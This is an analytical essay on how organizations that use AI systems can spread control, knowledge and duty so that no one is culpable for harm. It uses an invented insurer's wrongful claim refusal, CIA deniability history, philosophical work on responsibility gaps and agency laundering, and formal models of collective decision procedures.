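# How organizations use AI in ways that leave no one to blame, and how that can be prevented

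## What deniability is and what makes a person culpable

Deniability is the ability to credibly deny responsibility for an outcome because proof of control, knowledge or intent is missing. People can get it by lying convincingly or destroying records, but they can also get it honestly from the way an organization divides its work. For example, if one employee decides, another knows the facts and a third has the duty to object, each can tell the truth when something goes wrong and still escape blame. *Engineered deniability* is deniability that comes from how an organization or system is arranged, whether or not anyone intended it.

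Governments and companies worked this way long before they had computers. AI matters because organizations now delegate decisions about medical claims, loans and job applications to it. To delegate is to give a person or machine a task and the power to carry it out. The person or organization that delegates is the *principal*. When a principal delegates to a machine instead of an employee, there is no longer even an employee to blame. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision.

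### An insurer refuses a claim

In an invented case, a health insurer buys an AI system that reads claims and recommends paying or refusing them. A manager at the insurer has set a target of spending 8 percent less this year on care after hospital stays. An engineer at the system's developer adjusts the cutoff for refusal until the system would have saved that much on last year's claims. A clinician at the insurer must approve every refusal before it goes out.

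The system recommends refusing six weeks of rehabilitation to a stroke patient, and the clinician approves the recommendation. The refusal is wrong because the patient's policy covers the treatment and a hospital letter deep in the file explains why she needs it. She goes home without it and never recovers the use of her hand.

*Culpability* means deserving blame for an outcome, and it normally requires control over the outcome, knowledge of the risk and a duty to act. The clinician, the manager and the engineer each had two of these and can truthfully deny having the third. The clinician had control because she could have rejected the recommendation, and she had a duty because checking refusals is her job. But her screen showed a one-paragraph summary without the letter, so she did not know the refusal was wrong. The manager knew that such a target would bring more refusals and some mistakes,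 and he had a duty to run his department properly. But company rules bar managers from touching individual claims, so he did not control this one. The engineer controlled the cutoff and knew from her tests that a stricter one meant more wrong refusals. But the contract leaves every claim decision to the insurer, so deciding what patients receive was never her duty.

All three statements are true. Whether they excuse anyone depends on how one reads the conditions.

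### Control, knowledge and duty

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, control and knowledge (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The idea of fault adds a third, duty. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined blame as causation together with faulty action, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) starts from his definition. Lawyers look for much the same thing. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the standard legal procedure as identifying an actor, establishing a duty and connecting a breach of it to an injury. Inside an organization, duty should be listed separately because job descriptions and contracts can move it from one person to another without moving control or knowledge.

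The manager's denial depends on how we describe what happened. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that nobody may count as the cause of "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", while particular people did fail to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, the manager did not control the refusal of this patient's claim, but he did control the decision to set a target and never ask how the department was meeting it. The clinician did have *authority* over the refusal (the formal right to make the decision), but perhaps not *capacity* (the time, access and understanding needed to judge it).

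Her denial depends on what she knew, and philosophers disagree more about the knowledge that blame requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and the alternatives open to her. The clinician knew that she was approving a refusal but not that it was wrong. Philosophers also dispute how specific the awareness of consequences must be. Some require a belief that this particular kind of harm might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed. The difference is small with one doctor and one patient but large for the manager, who could be nearly certain that some of several thousand refusals would be wrong but had no idea which.

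"I did not know" is also a weak defense, since many philosophers hold that a person can be blamed for acting on a belief that falls short of knowledge. In the encyclopedia's example, a man poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a notorious liar. He had no good grounds for thinking it was arsenic, so strictly he did not know, but he is no less to blame. Similarly, a manager who believes because of office gossip that the system is refusing valid claims can truthfully deny knowing it, but on this view the lack of knowledge is not in itself an excuse.

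A person can also be at fault for being ignorant. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man at a fitness center presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks a woman's arm. If he had earlier thrown away the instruction booklet unread, he committed what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a *benighting act*, one that leaves a person ignorant of the wrongness of what he does later. A clinician who never asks for the full file may have done the same. Some philosophers argue that if the man did not realize that throwing the booklet away was wrong, he can be blamed for it only because of some still earlier fault, and the search for one can go further and further back without finding it. Taken strictly, this argument would excuse many people who work in offices. Its critics reply that if blame required conscious awareness of wrongdoing, people could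 shield themselves by not thinking about the question. That objection seems decisive at least for organizations, where not thinking about a question can be part of someone's routine.

### Paying without being to blame

Suppose now that everyone in the insurer's case was careful. The clinician read the whole file, but a scanner had garbled the hospital's letter. The manager had commissioned an outside test of the system, and the engineer had reported the error rate to people who judged it acceptable on good evidence. In that case, perhaps no person is culpable. Philosophers disagree about whether such a case leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no person meets the conditions for blame.

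The insurer owes the patient money either way, because it promised the treatment in a contract and did not provide it. In English and American law, a breach of contract normally creates a claim to damages without proof that anybody was careless. *Liability* is a legal obligation to pay or be punished, and it can exist without culpability. Cooper and colleagues describe strict liability, which compensates victims of certain kinds of incident without proof of fault, as a way to move "bad luck" from the victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, and lets a court seize and sell it to pay the judgment. Claimants could sue the ship without anyone thinking it was conscious, and this helped them because the ship was in port while its owner was often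 abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

*Accountability* is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens, on whom Cooper and colleagues draw, describes it as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or an oversight committee. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum may question and judge it, and sanctions may follow. If the insurer made its medical director answer to a regulator for every refusal, including those she never saw, she would be accountable without being culpable. If the insurer instead settled with the patient, paying in full and explaining nothing, it would be liable but almost entirely unaccountable. An apology from a leader doesn't provide the missing accountability. Thompson observes that leaders who ceremonially "take responsibility" typically suffer little, at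 least in politics, and that the search for the people who acted often stops there.

### From covert action to computing

The phrase "plausible denial" comes from American covert operations. The US Senate Intelligence Committee, under Senator Frank Church, examined the doctrine in its 1975 interim report on plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The doctrine was originally meant to hide US involvement from other countries. Officials then extended it to keep the President and senior staff from knowing about certain operations, so that they would not have to answer for them. Committees that approved covert actions served as "circuit breakers" for the President. Subordinates used euphemisms with their superiors or left things out.

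In August 1960 an adviser to President Eisenhower told one such committee that the President had "extremely strong feelings" about the need for "very straightforward action" against Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister of the Congo. The next day Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, cabled the agency's officer there that Lumumba's "removal" was an urgent objective. The cable could have meant removal from office, but Richard Bissell, who ran covert operations, believed it was an indirect way of saying that the President wanted Lumumba killed. The CIA later sent poison to the Congo. There is no evidence that anyone used it, and Congolese rivals killed Lumumba the following year. In 1975 the Senate Intelligence Committee could not establish whether Eisenhower had meant to authorize an assassination.

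The officials who did know about such plots didn't think it was their job to tell anyone. Bissell thought that Dulles should inform presidents about the attempts on Fidel Castro. William Harvey, who ran a later attempt, thought that his own superior, Richard Helms, should tell the new CIA director. Harvey also testified that April 1962 had been too early to mention the plot, and that August was too late because he had already decided to end it. The senators concluded that officials act more recklessly when they expect their decisions to stay secret. They based this judgment on a handful of operations, mostly within one agency, though they had more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony.

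Covert action depends on secrecy, but the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a kind of deniability that can exist without it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual answers, which assign responsibility by rank or to the organization as a whole, and proposed judging each official by what that person had caused and willed, and by which excuses were valid. Thompson (2014) narrows the excuse of ignorance by arguing that some patterns of fault are so common in organizations that any competent official should expect them, even without foreseeing who will commit them. He concedes that his method has limits. People who know about a defect may lack the power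 to fix it, while people with the power do not know about it, and the harm from a great failure can exceed the total harm for which individuals can fairly be blamed.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in computing and identified three more barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later updated all four for machine learning. Each of the four could arise in the insurer's case.

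| Barrier | What it obscures | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | Engineer, manager and clinician each supplied a part of the decision |
| "Bugs" | Whether anyone acted wrongly | The developer puts the refusal down to an error of the kind all software has |
| The computer as scapegoat | Which person should answer | The insurer tells the patient that the system refused the claim |
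| Ownership without liability | Whether those who profit must also answer | The developer keeps the software as a trade secret and disclaims harm in its contract |

Machine learning has made it more plausible to blame bugs, because statistical systems make errors that nobody can remove one by one. Cooper and colleagues imagine a medical system that detects tumors with 94 percent accuracy. Its makers can attribute any missed tumor to the expected 6 percent if the system performs as measured, or call the shortfall a bug if it performs worse. Neither explanation accounts for the people who decided that 6 percent was good enough. Medsker and Virmani similarly object to explaining what AI agents do by calling them "autonomous", because people defined the agent's permissions and authorized its deployment.

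### Deliberate or accidental

Nissenbaum worried about harms for which nobody steps forward, whether from honest puzzlement or from intentional avoidance. The same arrangement can come from either. The insurer's clinicians may see only summaries because a designer wanted a tidy screen, or because someone at the insurer preferred that they not see the hospital's letters. Either way, the patient loses the use of her hand, and the clinician can truthfully say that they didn't see the letters. But if the arrangement was deliberate, whoever chose it had control over it and knew its purpose, and is culpable for that choice even if nobody is culpable for the particular refusal. That person can avoid blame only as long as the arrangement appears accidental.

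Subordinates can leave officials out of a decision deliberately or in good faith, and the Senate Intelligence Committee recorded what look like examples of each. In 1961 the CIA passed carbines to dissidents in the Dominican Republic who hoped to kill the dictator Rafael Trujillo, and asked the State Department's representative there not to tell the department in Washington. He complied, and for several weeks neither the department nor the White House knew. In Chile in 1970, middle-level CIA officers sent machine guns to military plotters without consulting even the officer in charge of the program. The senators found no suggestion of bad faith. The officers had a broad instruction to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president and took it to cover the guns. In both cases officials who should have decided never got the chance, but only in the Dominican case is there evidence of a request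 for silence.

Inside a company, investigators can look for three kinds of evidence:

- **Internal warnings.** Suppose a nurse reported six months before the refusal that reviewers could not see hospital letters. It matters who received the report and what that person did next. Before the warning the arrangement may have been an accident. A manager who understood it and kept the arrangement made a choice.
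- **Rejected alternatives.** If the developer offered a screen with the full file and the insurer declined, the recorded reason is probably the best evidence available. Cost is an ordinary reason, though it can be a pretext. A lawyer's note that reviewers are safer not knowing is hard to explain innocently.
- **Who gained.** The insurer saved money on every wrong refusal that no patient appealed. This shows a motive and little else, because an insurer gains from accidental wrong refusals too.

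Sparse records do not by themselves prove guilt or innocence. People who arrange deniability on purpose have reason to write little down, but records also go missing for ordinary reasons. Helms commissioned and preserved the report of the CIA's 1967 inquiry into the plots, but had the working papers destroyed because they were sensitive and the report already contained their substance.

Whether by design or by accident, organizations that use AI produce deniability through a few mechanisms:

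- They divide a decision so that control, knowledge and duty fall to different people.
- A principal gives a machine a goal and leaves the method unsaid.
- A human reviewer signs without being able to check, and may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over.
- People avoid confirming what they believe is probably true, which lawyers call *willful blindness* and courts can treat as knowledge.
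- The organization passes the blame to its supplier, to its users or to the AI itself.

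## The dispute over responsibility gaps

In the version of the insurer's case where everyone was careful, the patient still lost her treatment, and perhaps nobody was to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether AI makes such cases more common, and about whether the people who chose to use the AI are as blameless as they seem.

### Machines that nobody controls

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would leave some harms with no one to blame. He started from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A more complicated machine comes with a manual, which gives the operator control by telling her what the machine will do. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. The argument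 runs:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. Some machines learn while they operate, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
3. Some of these machines cause harm.
4. Therefore, there are harms for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

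One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they cause.

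Machines that don't learn while in use can raise the same problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A user writes the request, but the developer's instructions, other agents and text planted by an outsider can also affect what the agent does.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is the phrase "in a particular case". The insurer's engineer could not predict that the system would refuse this patient, but she knew from her tests that a stricter cutoff meant more wrong refusals. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That may be right about a single refusal, but it doesn't excuse the decision to accept the error rate. Another of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmer made false alarms more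 likely to make missed cancers very rare, and Matthias counts this in the programmer's favor. If people can deserve credit for choosing which errors a system makes, the insurer's engineer can deserve blame for choosing more wrong refusals.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try:

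- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices that they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and is responsible if it does. But a shell does not choose its target. The more a weapon really chooses its own, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
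- **The machine.** Punishment has to make its object suffer, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer in a way that would satisfy a victim's family.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks no one could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, so he concludes that using them would be wrong.

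Sparrow's argument does little to help the insurer. He accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he thought all weapons at the time were like this. So is the insurer's system, since the manager chose the savings target and the engineer chose the cutoff. Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders do not fully control and who are too young to be responsible. He infers that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians, but most people would surely blame the commander who gave them guns.

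### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can also leave people without explanations and leave its makers and users unprepared to prevent harm.

| Gap | What is missing | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | The clinician, the manager and the engineer each have a good excuse |
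| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The clinician cannot tell the patient why the system recommended refusal |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain a decision to a forum such as a legislature | The insurer runs a state health plan, and state officials cannot say how the developer's system works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognize their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | The engineer thinks of wrong refusals as the insurer's problem |

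Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. A bureaucracy without AI can produce a culpability gap through the problem of many hands. A developer protecting a trade secret can refuse to explain even an understandable program.

Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. Strict liability, for example, does not guarantee the patient an explanation, and a rich company might pay damages and continue as before. Better technical explanations are also limited, because an expert who can work out months later why the system refused a claim does not help a clinician who has to decide today.

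### Doubts about the gap

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect such disagreements to an older one about what responsibility is. Some philosophers think that a person is responsible because it is appropriate, within our practices, to hold her responsible. If so, new practices might close a gap. Others think that blaming her is appropriate only if she is already responsible. On that view, blaming the clinician more readily would not make her more culpable, and it would be unfair if she has a good excuse. The second view seems better for organizations, since they can influence whom people blame.

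Other critics ask why a gap would matter. In a 2022 article, the philosopher Peter Königs challenged those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when gaps occur and what is bad about them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. When a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it.

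Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. If engineers set the standard themselves, they may honestly conclude that no one is to blame even though the public would disagree. In the careful version of the insurer's case, it matters whether the people who judged the error rate acceptable answered to patients or only to the insurer.

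Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that the real problem is control. In their view, either a harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. But people can lack enough control to keep the machine's risks at a morally acceptable level, which Hindriks and Veluwenkamp call a *control gap*. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, similarly look for mismatches between the responsibility a person has on paper and the control she actually has. This is useful because an organization can check for such a mismatch before anyone is hurt. But showing that someone must be indirectly to blame does not identify that person, and an insurer's staff can rely on that to avoid blame.

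### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, usually too many people are responsible. His argument is about *answerability*, which is weaker than blame. A person is answerable for a harm if others can properly ask her for her reasons. On Kiener's account, this is true of anyone who caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required.

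Kiener illustrates this with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call the death bad luck and say that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that he owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. His reasons for protecting the child still apply after she dies, and now require the next best thing. Other philosophers disagree, including David Shoemaker, who holds that the driver is not answerable because the accident reflects nothing about his judgment.

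If the lorry drives itself, many people may be in the driver's position, including the software engineers, testers, compliance officers, display designers and the user. In the insurer's case, the patient could at least ask the clinician and the manager for an answer. The engineer's position is less clear. Her contract leaves claim decisions to the insurer, but a contract does not obviously cancel a moral duty to avoid building something dangerous.

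Kiener's argument can succeed without closing the culpability gap, because a person can owe an answer and still have an excuse. It also leaves the patient with the practical problem of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each of several responsible people can point to the others. If she asked all three, each could accurately describe someone else's part instead of their own.

Two proposals would make it clearer who should come forward. Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) argues that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they build, and so should take responsibility for the harms even when they are not at fault. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* suggests that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check" before a robot goes into action, accepting responsibility for whatever it does. Both arrangements would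 give victims someone to approach, but they would not make a careful volunteer culpable, and a leader who accepts responsibility in advance may lose no more by it than the politicians Thompson describes.

### When a gap might be welcome

Victims often want punishment as well as an answer. In 2016, John Danaher described a *retribution gap*, which arises when people want to punish someone for a serious harm, but a robot caused it and there may be no suitable person to punish. One danger is that they will find a scapegoat, and the clinician who signed the refusal would be an obvious choice.

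Danaher has also defended some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) compares three ways of coping. People can pretend that the choice is not tragic, delegate it, or accept the burden themselves. All three have drawbacks. Delegating to another person moves the burden onto that person, and delegating to a machine partly avoids this problem. Danaher sees this as a reason to accept a responsibility gap in some tragic choices, though not in general.

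This is a reasonable defense of a hospital that openly adopts a system for allocating ventilators. It does not apply to the insurer, because the patient's policy already entitled her to rehabilitation. Money was scarce because a manager had set a target that he could have set differently, though he might still describe the refusal as a tragic choice.

### Blame through an earlier choice

Most of these arguments concern what people could control once the machine was running. In an organization, somebody also chose the machine and decided how others would work with it. If those decisions took control away from the people working with the machine, whoever made them may be to blame for what followed.

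Philosophers call this kind of blame *tracing*. A person can be to blame for something she could not control at the time, because she is to blame for an earlier choice that led to it. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2019) discusses H. L. A. Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain may have been too drunk to steer by then, but she chose to drink while she was sober, in command and able to foresee the danger. A benighting act works the same way, except that the earlier choice removes knowledge rather than control.

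Matthias allows for something like this in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. It is a different point if the only question is who caused the executive's wait, but it is the main point for an organization deciding whether to install the elevator.

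Santoni de Sio and Mecacci state the principle more firmly. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. A car company manager can also be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behavior. They find the principle harder to apply to developers, who have less power over such decisions.

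Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the harm when she made the earlier choice. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately became a jerk because he thought it would make him popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays off some employees rudely without noticing. He seems to be to blame, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen those layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff could have foreseen that a jerk would treat some people badly, and that this is enough to blame him.

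If their reply is right, the insurer's manager did not need to foresee the stroke patient's refusal. What he could foresee depends on the details:

- **He knew the risk.** The engineer told him that a stricter cutoff would produce more wrong refusals, and he asked for it anyway. His choice carries blame for the kind of harm he was warned about, including this refusal.
- **He could have found out.** Nobody told him, but an ordinary test would have shown the problem. He is to blame for not asking, and probably for the refusals that an answer would have prevented.
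- **Nobody could have known.** The system passed years of honest tests. Then a hospital changed its software, and the system began to misread its letters in a way that no expert had anticipated. There is no earlier fault to trace the refusal to, though there will be one if the insurer ignores the first complaints.

A real culpability gap is most plausible in the last situation. That situation should be uncommon for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, because its users can measure its errors and will normally know that it makes some. The excuse also gets weaker as knowledge of the risk spreads. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for crimes by their AI agents when the risk was common knowledge.

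Responsibility is harder to trace when nobody chose the whole arrangement. One committee may have bought the system, another shortened the clinicians' summaries, and a third raised the clinicians' quotas, each for a sensible reason. Each committee may be slightly at fault for not asking what the others were doing, but even taken together, those faults may be less serious than the patient's loss.

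### Agency laundering

Even when an earlier choice was culpable, people outside the organization may not know that anyone made it. Rubel and colleagues use the term *agency laundering* for hiding one's own part in a decision behind a machine, a committee or some other process. The comparison is with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the income of an honest business. On Rubel and colleagues' definition, a person or organization launders its agency only if all five of these conditions hold:

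1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something or someone else plays a part in causing what happens there.
3. It suggests that this other party's actions have a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how much it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

Their main example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish an unpopular subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee of people she knows will vote for abolition, and tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. In another version, she leaves the decision to a committee because she believes in departmental democracy, although she can predict the same vote. This is not laundering, because she only has to explain why she delegated the decision, and she can do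 so honestly.

So delegating a decision and knowing how it would come out is not enough to count as laundering. Rubel and colleagues draw the same contrast between two of Uber's practices. Its app reminded drivers that they were close to an earnings goal, and the company openly said that this was meant to keep them driving. Rubel and colleagues do not count that as laundering. The app also told drivers when to expect higher "surge" fares. Drivers who responded increased the supply of cars, which made the higher fares less likely, and some arrived to find ordinary ones. Uber's chief executive had said that the market was setting the price, but Uber had designed the pricing system and used its predictions to bring the drivers out, so Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering.

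The insurer meets the first two conditions by using the system on claims. It meets the others if it tells patients that an objective medical tool found their treatment unnecessary, without mentioning the savings target that determined the cutoff. The patient would then argue only about her medical condition, when she should also be arguing about the target. If the insurer disclosed the target and explained how it affected the cutoff, the refusal would still be wrong, but it would not count as laundering.

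The definition does not require an intention to deceive, so it can apply to an arrangement that came about by accident. In 2017 journalists found that Facebook's advertising system let them target people in a category called "Jew hater", which software had generated from users' profiles. Facebook said that it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues believe Facebook but still call this laundering, because the company pointed to the algorithm and did not explain why it had built a system with so little human oversight. Leaving out intent makes the charge easier to prove but also less serious, since giving an evasive explanation is not as bad as rigging a committee.

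A company cannot be morally responsible for misuse that it had no reasonable way of knowing about, and Rubel and colleagues accept that this limits how much agency it can launder. They leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but they point out that claiming one can itself be a way of laundering agency. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop around an apartment and injures a child. Suppose the manufacturer never fully tested whether the robot could knock over a toddler, and then says machine learning made the injury impossible to anticipate. The manufacturer would be using the robot's unpredictability to avoid explaining why it sold the robot.

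## Decision structures that leave nobody responsible

An organization's rules about who can overturn a decision affect who is responsible for it. Suppose the insurer adds a committee that reviews refusals alongside the clinician. Both or neither may be responsible for a wrong refusal, depending on how the rules combine their votes. Several researchers have studied such cases mathematically. They describe a decision procedure by listing the participants, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions.

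### Gaps and diffusion

These researchers start from the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done "only if he could have done otherwise". The wording is from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued against the principle. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a strict version, in which a person is *counterfactually responsible* for a bad outcome if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if some combination of actions leads to a bad outcome for which nobody is counterfactually responsible. It allows diffusion if some combination makes two or more people responsible. The definition covers only control, so a responsible person may still have an excuse based on what they knew or what their duties were.

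Jiang and Naumov illustrate diffusion with two factories on a river. The fish die only if both factories pollute.

| | Factory B pollutes | Factory B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory A pollutes** | Fish die | Fish live |
| **Factory A does not** | Fish live | Fish live |

If both pollute, both are responsible, because each could have saved the fish alone. Each can also point to the other.

Their example of a gap is clemency for an innocent prisoner on death row. In many US states, the prisoner lives only if a state board and the governor both support clemency.

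| | Governor grants | Governor does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Board supports** | Prisoner lives | Prisoner dies |
| **Board does not** | Prisoner dies | Prisoner dies |

If the board and the governor both refuse clemency, neither is counterfactually responsible, because if either had supported it, the other might still have refused.

Each of them did guarantee the execution by refusing, which some logicians treat as a separate form of responsibility called "seeing to it". Shi (2023) studies both forms in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*. Most people would surely blame a board that knowingly refused clemency to an innocent man, whatever the governor was going to do. So a gap in Jiang and Naumov's sense doesn't prove that nobody is to blame, but it does let each participant offer the truthful excuse that acting differently might have changed nothing.

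### Two rules for reversing a refusal

Suppose the clinician and the committee each consider the refusal in the stroke patient's case without knowing what the other will do. If the insurer reverses a refusal only when both object, the procedure works like the clemency table, and neither is responsible when both stay silent. If either can reverse the refusal alone, it works like the pollution table, and both are responsible if neither objects.

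This table shows who is counterfactually responsible if the refusal stands:

| Who objects | Both must object, deciding separately | Both must object, clinician goes first | Either can reverse it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nobody | Nobody | Clinician and committee |
| Only the clinician | Nobody | Committee | (Refusal reversed) |
| Only the committee | Nobody | Nobody | (Refusal reversed) |

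An insurer could require two reviewers to agree before it refuses treatment, or require two to agree before it pays, and describe either rule as a double check. Under the first rule, one reviewer's objection to a refusal protects the patient. Under the second, either reviewer can block payment alone, so each can say that objecting to a refusal might have made no difference.

The strict definition seems too lenient when the clinician objects and the committee, deciding separately, does not. The committee's objection would have saved the claim, yet the definition does not hold the committee responsible, only because it could not count on the clinician to object. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) uses a weaker test, under which a person is responsible if they helped to cause an outcome and had another option that was less likely to contribute to it. By that test, anyone who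 stays silent while a wrong refusal stands is responsible under either rule.

### The order of decisions

Organizations can shrink a responsibility gap by having people decide in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones chose. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles, in a competition that disqualifies the team unless Ann wears the same color as at least one of the men. If all three choose costumes separately and turn up in different colors, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, both men are responsible for a failure, because each could have matched her. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible, because she could have matched either man, while neither man could have guaranteed that she would match him.

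When people decide in turn, the later ones know what the earlier ones chose, but they can't always change the outcome. If the clemency board goes first and refuses, the governor can do nothing about it. The board could not have guaranteed clemency either, so the gap remains. If the clinician and the committee must both object to stop a refusal, and the clinician goes first, the committee becomes responsible only for refusals to which she objected. Taking turns cannot remove existing diffusion, because anyone who could prevent the harm without knowing the others' choices can still do so.

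A person who makes the final decision may still not know how to prevent a bad outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give the example of drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one. He could always pick the winning straw, but it would be strange to blame him for losing when he could not see which one it was. They therefore hold a person responsible only if that person could have prevented the outcome and knew how. The insurer's clinician is in Bob's position if she must avoid both wrong refusals and wrong payments, but the summary she sees looks the same whether the claim should be refused or paid. Giving her the final decision without the file makes her responsible only on paper, because she cannot tell which decision is right.

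### Responsibility for the gap itself

When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov (2025) call this *second-order responsibility* in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. One of their examples is a conference paper that nobody reviewed. A reviewer who was assigned the paper is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned it, no reviewer is responsible, and the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is.

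A person has second-order responsibility if the outcome fell into a gap and they could have kept it out of the gap whatever the others did. The clemency board has this responsibility when it goes first and refuses clemency, because if it had supported clemency, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for his death. For cases where still nobody is responsible, Jiang and Naumov define a third order in the same way, and so on. They prove that if *n* people each act once, in a fixed sequence, and the harm was avoidable, then somebody is responsible at order *n* or lower.

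The idea is most useful when the person who chose the procedure counts as one of the participants. Suppose the insurer's manager first decides whether reversing a refusal requires objections from both reviewers or just one. He requires both, neither objects, and the refusal stands. The manager is not responsible in the ordinary counterfactual sense, because two silent reviewers would have let the refusal stand under either rule. But he could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for it, so he has second-order responsibility. If the clinician went first, she has it too, because her objection would have made the committee responsible. If the two reviewers decided separately, only the manager has it.

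An alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest one that could have prevented the harm by acting together. That would cover the board and the governor, but Jiang and Naumov object that holding a group responsible lets its members blame one another.

### When only the AI could have prevented the harm

In these models, an AI system can be a participant like any other. If the insurer let its system refuse claims with no human review, the system alone could have prevented a wrong refusal by paying the claim. The system would then be the responsible party, so the procedure would have no gap, provided that software can bear responsibility.

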